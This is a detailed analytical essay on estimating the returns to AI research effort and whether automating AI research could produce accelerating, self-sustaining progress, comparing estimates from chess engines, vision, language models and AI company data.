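Tadepalli applied this method to AI in October 2026. Efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. These are continuous growth rates, so each year efficiency rose by a factor of e^0.92, or 2.5, and staff by a factor of e^0.86, or 2.4.

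The staff figure averages two measures of hiring since late 2022, one for OpenAI alone and one for leading AI companies together. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measures, and the estimate of r depends heavily on which measure one trusts.

| Measure of efficiency | Weight | Growth rate per year | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a set score on a science test | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
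| Computing power needed to train a language model | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bottom row uses results from Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most past gains to innovations that become more valuable in larger training runs. Leaving those innovations out lowers r to about a tenth. The 95% confidence interval for language model training runs from one doubling every 4.5 months to one every 14.3 months. That uncertainty alone would put r anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1, so it could be below or above 1.

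Tadepalli's 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, and 56% of the simulated values exceed one. The data also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, the running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other measures go back to 2012.

### Chess engines and other software

The best data on software research come from Stockfish, a free chess program and one of the strongest. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used records of its development in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Epoch AI summarised.

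Whenever Stockfish's developers improve the program, they estimate how many points the change adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. More computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so the researchers could convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in computing time. If an update adds as many points as doubling the computing time would, efficiency has doubled. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

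Because the records are frequent, the researchers could follow changes in effort and efficiency over time instead of comparing two averages. They estimate that r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above this estimate, so the result weakly favours slowing progress but does not rule out acceleration. Stockfish also suits the model of automated research unusually well, because its efficiency is measured by the computing power needed to run the program. But every test uses computing power, so the number of tests measures a mixture of labour and computing power.

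Epoch AI had much poorer data for four other kinds of software:

- computer vision
- reinforcement learning
- SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true
- linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule

In each case, the only efficiency figure was an average growth rate over several years. The researchers measured effort by counting the people who had published relevant work. They began with a wide range of possible values for r and gave more weight to those that fitted the observed growth rate. The resulting central estimates are 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming.

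All four estimates exceed one, but none by a statistically significant margin. Each field has only one data point, which is too few to test whether the Jones law fits that field. Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on the chess result, though it still considers an r above one very plausible for software.

Returns look far lower in the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Doubling efficiency takes 16 times the cumulative effort at an r of 0.25, compared with 1.6 times at the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision.

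### Estimates for AI research as a whole

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combine evidence from several fields, starting with how quickly language models become more efficient. The computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months, but that figure leaves out improvements made after the initial training. The price of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

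Training efficiency has improved at very different rates in other AI fields. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months for image recognition and every 25 days for the computer game Dota, though the Dota analysis was rougher and covered a shorter period.

Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Together, these rates suggest an r of about 4, though they warn readers to take this with "an especially large grain of salt". Their best guess for r in AI is between 1 and 4, partly because better capabilities and improvements after training could each raise r by up to a factor of two. They lower the range to 0.5 to 2 if computing hardware is held fixed.

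In a 2025 essay, Parker Whitfill and Ho, who also worked on the chess estimate, made new estimates. They used the earlier work's statistical approach and measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. For reinforcement learning, Chan and colleagues report a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible with either rapid acceleration or a sharp slowdown.

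The separate values of λ and β behind these estimates look unrealistic. Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above one would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers working at the same time help each other. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge a similar problem in earlier estimates and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either value alone.

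Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it for everything they think it leaves out.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
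| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r because a developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden treat the improvement in the model as worth 2 doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

To adjust for hardware, they compare two measurements of progress in vision. Efficiency doubled every nine months in Epoch AI's analysis but only every 16 months in OpenAI's, which held performance at a fixed level. They attribute the difference to the move to larger hardware and multiply r by 9/16. Applying this correction directly to the starting estimate of 1.4 would give 0.8. Their final figure therefore exceeds one only because of the upward adjustments, which have the least data behind them.

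The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits, about ten orders of magnitude away. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. Their range, 0.4 to 3.6, is simply 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. Their roughly 60% chance of acceleration follows from that choice, so it is a judgement rather than a measured probability.

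### The estimates side by side

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | Publishing researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | Publishing researchers | 1.6 | – |
| Epoch AI | SAT solvers | Publishing researchers | 3.5 | – |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming | Publishing researchers | 1.1 | – |
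| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Several measures | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed hardware | Several measures | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, fixed hardware | Adjusted vision estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI, mainly running costs | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
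| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | Research spending | 0.32 | – |
| Epoch AI | US economy | Research spending | 0.25 | – |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Those for computer vision and language models are 90% intervals, and the Forethought ranges are judgements.

These numbers are not independent, so counting how many exceed one can mislead. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's vision estimate, and Eth and Davidson draw an important part of their evidence from it. Tadepalli uses the same underlying measurement of progress in vision, which makes up a sixth of the efficiency figure. An error in that measurement would affect several rows.

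The rows also don't all describe the same quantity. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already accounts for computing power no longer growing, while Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 does not.

### The effect of growing computing power

All of the AI estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly buying more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high.

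Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how large the difference could be. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and spending on computing power at 1.3. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort, based on its share of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which puts the share at 59%. A more careful calculation raises it to about 75%.

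| Calculation | r |
|---|---|
| Count only staff as effort (1.1 ÷ 0.85) | 1.29 |
| Count computing power as two thirds of effort (1.1 ÷ 1.15) | 0.96 |
| Then hold computing power fixed | 0.32 |

The last step divides r by three. If labour supplies a third of effort and computing power doesn't grow, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies total effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of their other central estimates fall below one.

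Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3. Their model assumes that computing power accounts for half of software progress. If computing power had grown as fast as the research workforce, the correction would be from 4 to 2, and their final estimate would be about 0.8. They justify the smaller correction by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as a full training run. Because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, developers have not been able to run many more of these experiments each year.

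A fixed stock of chips may be less of an obstacle than the division by three implies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might therefore learn a lot from small experiments.

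But the largest gains may be the hardest to find this way. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale also take the most computing power to discover and test. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale.

Given these arguments, an r measured while computing power was growing is probably too high for a world in which that growth has stopped, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

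### Who counts as a researcher

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. These came largely from work on computer vision, which a count of language papers would leave out, but a count of all AI papers would include much research that never helped language models.

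Staff numbers at AI companies leave out useful work at universities and elsewhere. This affects r only if the number of uncounted researchers has grown at a different rate from the number counted, which it probably has. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff grow by about 23% a year across the AI sector, but more than double each year at leading companies. With the sector-wide growth rate, the same efficiency data would give an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07.

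Neither figure is obviously right. Leading companies borrow many ideas from outside, which favours the wider count. But outside researchers often can't test whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models, so their contributions may be less useful. The average ability of researchers may also have changed as companies hired more of them.

A newer problem is that staff numbers leave out the work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. These figures overstate AI's share of the research, since people still chose most of the projects. But if AI has made each employee more productive, effort has grown faster than staff numbers, and r is lower than the ratio suggests. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied little of the research effort during the period in question, but this assumption will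 become less reasonable for later data.

Chan and colleagues recommend collecting data on how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. This would show how fast each input has grown and how much companies rely on it.

### Cheaper training and cheaper running

Most estimates of r are based on the computing power needed to train AI, but the number of AI researchers that the available chips can support depends on the computing power needed to run each one. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI instead measures how much practice a system needs to learn a task.

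Davidson and Houlden use Chinchilla scaling to convert between training and running costs. Under that rule, a developer with four times the computing power would make a model twice as large and train it on twice as much data. A method that makes training four times as efficient might therefore let a model half the size do the same job, which would halve the running cost. The running cost might fall by up to a factor of four, depending on where the gain came from. Running efficiency therefore doubles at between half the rate of training efficiency and the same rate.

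They apply this to the vision estimate and lower it from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to cut running costs, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or training a small model to imitate a large one. This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on their guess about how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth.

Tadepalli measures running costs more directly, using prices. The price of reaching a set score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of this fall did not come from better algorithms. Among models that anyone can download, the improvement on a test of graduate-level science was about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is close to the rate for training, which suggests that confusing the two rates may not matter much in practice.

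However, developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. Using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running costs to about a tenth. If larger training budgets caused part of the fall in prices, that part would not continue with a fixed stock of chips.

Any estimate based on cost may also be too low, because it leaves out the extra value of more capable AI researchers.

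### From steady growth to a sudden jump

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives r only if both rates have been steady for long enough. Suppose that in a hypothetical field λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Effort has long grown at a rate of 0.2 a year and efficiency at 0.24. Then companies start hiring much faster, and the growth rate of effort rises to 0.86. Efficiency growth speeds up only gradually, so the ratio drops to 0.28 at first. Three years later it is still only about 0.7, although the true value of r has been 1.2 throughout.

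Hiring at AI companies surged after ChatGPT appeared, so estimates of r that rely on staff numbers since 2022 may be too low. If reasoning models brought a temporary burst of efficiency gains, data from those years would instead make r look too high. Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates for efficiency and had to assume constant progress, so they could not detect either problem.

Automation would also take research far outside the conditions in which the Jones law has been tested, since Chan and colleagues note that the evidence comes from growth of a few percent a year. If AI multiplied research effort much faster than that, progress could be slowed by experiments that must run one after another and by other limits. Estimates of r would then be of little use for predicting the speed of progress, even if they were accurate for the past.

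The value of r may also change as software improves. Davidson and Houlden start their central simulation with an r of 1.2 and 11 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. In it, r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude, so it drops below one after roughly two, and progress then starts to slow. They acknowledge that r could fall much faster, or could barely fall until software is close to its limits.

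### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They think experiments would now be more useful, and they propose three kinds.

One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with different combinations of algorithms and data. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, but they would not rule it out, because AI could also improve data by filtering it, checking it and writing new problems. The comparison on Dwarkesh Patel's website is a small experiment of this type, in which better data helped more than better training recipes. It did not measure how much research effort either improvement took, which is also needed to estimate r.

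Another experiment would randomly give researchers different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. This would test the correction that lowers r by a factor of three. If computing power accounts for two thirds of effort, a team with a tenth of the usual amount should progress 79% more slowly with a λ of one, or 60% more slowly with a λ of 0.6. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, expected to be only 40% slower. That estimate implies that computing power accounts for between about 20% and 40% of effort, so holding it fixed would lower r by much less.

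A study that suddenly took away most of a human research team's chips would have to last long enough for people to adapt, since they might do badly at first and then learn to design smaller experiments. Even then, the results might not apply to AI systems doing research, which could spend far more time analysing each result.

The third proposal is to test algorithms that work well in small training runs in progressively larger ones. If the best algorithms at small scale usually remained the best at large scale, AI researchers could make fast progress with small experiments. If the ranking kept changing, they would need large runs to find out what works, and a fixed stock of chips would slow them much more. University researchers could run the smaller tests, but a test at the scale of the most advanced models would take as much computing power as training one, which only a few companies could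 afford.

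## Whether automated AI research outruns diminishing returns

The threshold of one for r, the returns to research effort, applies only if AI does all the research. In 2026 people still do part of it, so we cannot determine from r alone whether progress will accelerate.

### While people still do part of the research

Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by e%. Effort is then proportional to A^e, and putting this into the Jones law makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(λe−β). Growth speeds up if λe is larger than β. Dividing both by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

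r · e > 1

In the simplest model of full automation, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so e is one and only r matters. Under partial automation, e may be much smaller. If doubling the AI workforce raises a company's total research effort by only 23%, because the human staff cannot keep up with it, e is about 0.3. To outrun diminishing returns, r would then have to exceed 3.3, and most estimates of r are below 2.

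However, e can be greater than one, because better AI can take over tasks that only people could do before, as well as doing its existing tasks more efficiently. If a doubling of efficiency multiplied research effort by 2.5 in this way, e would be 1.3, and progress would accelerate even with an r of 0.8. This extra gain ends when no new tasks are left for AI to take over.

### How much research effort each gain in capability adds

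Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the link between better AI and research effort would have to be for automated research to outrun diminishing returns. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

They take r to be about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year. Among past models, the index rose by about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute, so doubling efficiency should add 4.5 points even without new chips. If r is one, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, which is about 15% more effort per point. If each point adds more than that to research effort, progress accelerates by itself.

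The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

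Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, since the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point. Research effort also includes computing power for experiments, as well as engineers' productivity. If labour accounts for half of research effort, quadrupling labour only doubles that effort, and the return is again 4% per point.

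The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate is recent and also covers improvements made after initial training. If it is right, a return of 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would push r back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

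The 9% is also an average over a period in which the return was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive, and the other eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the return would have risen from 5% per point to 12%. Two of the co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

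Progress can also speed up a great deal without becoming self-sustaining. At 9% per point, the feedback has about 56% of the strength required for progress to sustain itself. Each 1% gain in efficiency from outside the feedback loop, for instance from hiring more people, leads to a further 0.56% gain, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If companies kept expanding their staff and computing power at the usual rate, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback, but growth would gradually slow if they stopped expanding.

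An acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter in most other work. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and mathematics, while improving much more slowly at the rest. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, although a very strong narrow system might discover new methods, such as learning from far fewer examples, that help AI improve more broadly.

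### Task coverage and the supply of AI labour

The index combines two kinds of progress that Tadepalli thinks researchers should measure separately. AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, and it can produce more work per chip on the tasks it already does. In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

In the model, research tasks depend on each other, so neglecting one holds back the whole project. The table shows how much more research a company could do than with its human staff alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another. The left column shows how much labour the company's chips can supply compared with its human staff.

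| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 times | 11 times | 11 times |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 times | 68 times | 101 times |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, research never exceeds about six times the original level, because people still have to do the other half and that limits the pace. If AI can do nearly all of the tasks but the chips supply only as much labour as the staff, total research only doubles. Teaching AI more tasks then only divides the same amount of AI labour among more tasks.

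Tadepalli estimates the first kind of progress from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the distribution of times that people take on METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people have to do 10% of the work, one doubling lowers that to 4% and another to 1.6%.

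On these figures, task coverage improves much faster than it needs to. Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the most research that the human staff could support with unlimited AI labour about elevenfold, and a twofold rise would be enough. But this relies heavily on METR's tasks resembling AI research. When tasks are hard to test, such as choosing which research direction to pursue, AI may not become able to do the shorter ones before the longer ones.

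The supply of AI labour is much closer to the threshold, with Tadepalli estimating an r of 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the range allowed for each input in the model. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency had a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

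The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it could overstate acceleration. It may understate acceleration in other ways, because people in the model always keep some share of the tasks, and an AI with better judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient worker. The model therefore cannot show what would happen if AI could do all of the research.

### What could follow full automation

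In the Forethought paper that also estimates r and the limits of software, Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when AI can do all AI research, and they assume that the supply of chips is fixed. They estimate that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central value of 8. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r.

They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth in less than one year. Like their estimate of r, these probabilities are based largely on judgement.

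The initial speed-up can account for much of this even if progress does not accelerate afterwards. At eight times the usual pace, one year brings eight years of software progress. If software had previously supplied half of all AI progress, that would equal four years of overall progress.

Even if r were below one, the initial speed-up would fade slowly. With an r of 0.8 and a λ of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 10%. If automation initially made progress eight times faster, efficiency would have to double 20 times, a roughly millionfold gain, before progress slowed to its old pace. If a doubling took nine months before automation, those 20 doublings would take a little over six years instead of 15. Diminishing returns would prevent runaway acceleration in this example, but AI would still improve enormously.

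AI could also accelerate other technologies that in turn help AI research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, where several fields of research improve each other and economic growth pays for more investment. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up both software and chip research by 0.6%, and that a 1% improvement in chips does the same. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because that requires each 1% improvement to speed up the field's own research by more than 1%. But a 1% improvement in both speeds up research in each by 1.2%, so they could keep accelerating together.

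The same can happen through money, because better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop. These loops are already operating, though, and an estimate that holds chips fixed leaves them out.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the software loop even after full automation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on how leading AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of the two. In one version, labour replaced computing power easily, so an enormous AI workforce could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the most important experiments, labour could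 hardly replace computing power, and extra researchers would soon have nothing useful to do. Both versions use data from the same few companies, which cannot yet settle the question.

### The case that the feedback is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback from AI improving AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but doesn't expect runaway progress to superintelligence. In Naam's view, benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in real research, and AI companies need exponentially growing resources just to maintain their current pace. Better AI may then be one more input they need to avoid slowing down.

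The model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Naam also uses, easily produces a gap of that size. If AI has only doubled engineers' productivity, and labour makes up half of research effort, each index point adds about 2% to research effort, a seventh of the 15% threshold. The 9% estimate assumes that engineers' reports of their productivity are accurate and that their productivity makes up the whole of research effort, so Naam's more cautious reading is at least as reasonable for the period up to early 2026. It is less convincing as a forecast, because an average since 2025 is a poor guide to a return that is rising. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

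The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes a more general case against the hypothesis that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim and argues that its supporters have not provided the strong evidence it needs. Accelerating growth is unusual, and there are ordinary reasons to expect it to stop. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers eventually reach physical limits.

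Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If the same is true of intelligence, AI could repeatedly double its efficiency and become only a little more capable each time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index follows this pattern, since each doubling of effective compute adds the same 4.5 points. But equal gains on the index can add increasing amounts of research effort. If every point adds 20% to research effort, 4.5 points multiply it by about 2.3, and with an r of one, progress accelerates even though each doubling still adds the same number of points. If every point adds only 5%, each doubling raises research effort by about 25%, and progress slows. Thorstad's observation therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence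 explosion, but it means supporters have to show how much research a more capable AI can do, as well as how quickly its score rises.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of chess engines that found an r of 0.83, doubts that software research could accelerate for long by itself. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that better algorithms have come from experiments and growing computing power as much as from thinking. If so, a sudden abundance of automated researchers would soon run short of the other inputs. Erdil still expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth, but by doing many kinds of work, including producing more chips.

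Whitfill and Wu's second analysis, unlike their first, supports Erdil on this point. Erdil also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Past researchers did not become more intelligent

Most evidence of diminishing returns comes from fields where problems got harder and researchers became more numerous and got better tools, but their brains stayed the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Chip designers kept Moore's law going for decades with brains that thought no faster in 2010 than in 1970. If their thinking had sped up along with the chips, they would have had far more time to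 think between chip generations.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on increases in intelligence itself is human evolution. Human brains are roughly three to four times as large as chimpanzees', and natural selection kept enlarging them even though they use a lot of energy. That probably would not have happened if each increase had brought much smaller benefits than the last. As a result, humans can do things that no number of chimpanzees could do, such as design computers.

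This argument is a good reason not to apply an r measured on human researchers directly to AI, but it doesn't establish that r is high for AI. Evolution selected for survival rather than scientific ability, and early humans had not used up the easy discoveries in any science. A smarter researcher may still have to wait for experiments. But the argument suggests that the estimates are most likely to be wrong in counting AI researchers as if they were extra people. If AI becomes better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments, it will learn more from each one, and such a count will understate what it can do.

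The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues partly allows for this, because a higher index score stands for more intelligent AI as well as cheaper AI. But their data come from models that mostly helped human researchers, so the data cannot show what AI would add if its judgement were better than any person's.

### What AI companies' own data show

Some of the newest evidence comes from inside AI companies, where AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI but cannot yet let it design a successor alone. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the paper's comparison of research decisions by people and AI, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time,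 and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

METR (2026) estimates how much research output rises when the amount of code written rises eightfold. It assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that engineers used to spend half of their time writing code. In one standard economic model, overall output then rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. All the models that METR tried gave a factor of more than two. The assumption about quality matters because AI may write longer or less useful code than people do.

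OpenAI has automated some kinds of research work more than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks with low success rates would increasingly limit the speed of the whole research process.

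*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

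METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

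If the pace has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall growth to double. If algorithms supplied two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.

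Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes the speed-up in algorithms to be two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much labour is needed today. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

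This would be a much stronger effect than the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used. At 15% per index point, going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain takes about seven points. If Anthropic's internal models gained fewer points than that between the two reports, the recent return was above the threshold, assuming that engineers' productivity represents all research effort. If labour is only half of research effort, the models' gain would have to be under four points. Both figures are self-reports, however, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

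In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and METR's check on training compute would not rule out that extra computing power as a cause. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tripling progress with the same computing power would take more than seven times the labour, but only three times if the company also triples its computing power for research. After correcting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

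The distinction matters because an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues with computing hardware held fixed. AI labour and new chips together could double Anthropic's progress even if the feedback between AI and research were much too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. A return of 9% per point gives a multiplier of 2.3, which would be large enough to account for a doubling, but this multiplier describes efficiency rather than capability as a whole and would take time to build up.

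Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. Replacing Tadepalli's 131-day doubling time with 3.6 months would raise the estimated growth in task coverage by about a fifth. It would barely change the 49% result, because coverage was already growing fast enough in most simulations and efficiency was the usual obstacle.

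The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then beat that trend in November 2026 with a score of 174, five points above the previous record. If each point adds 9% to research effort, a rise of 14 points a year would multiply that effort by about 3.4 every year, which is already as much as companies used to gain each year from hiring and new chips together. But part of the rise in the index comes from larger training runs, and that part would disappear if computing power stopped growing.

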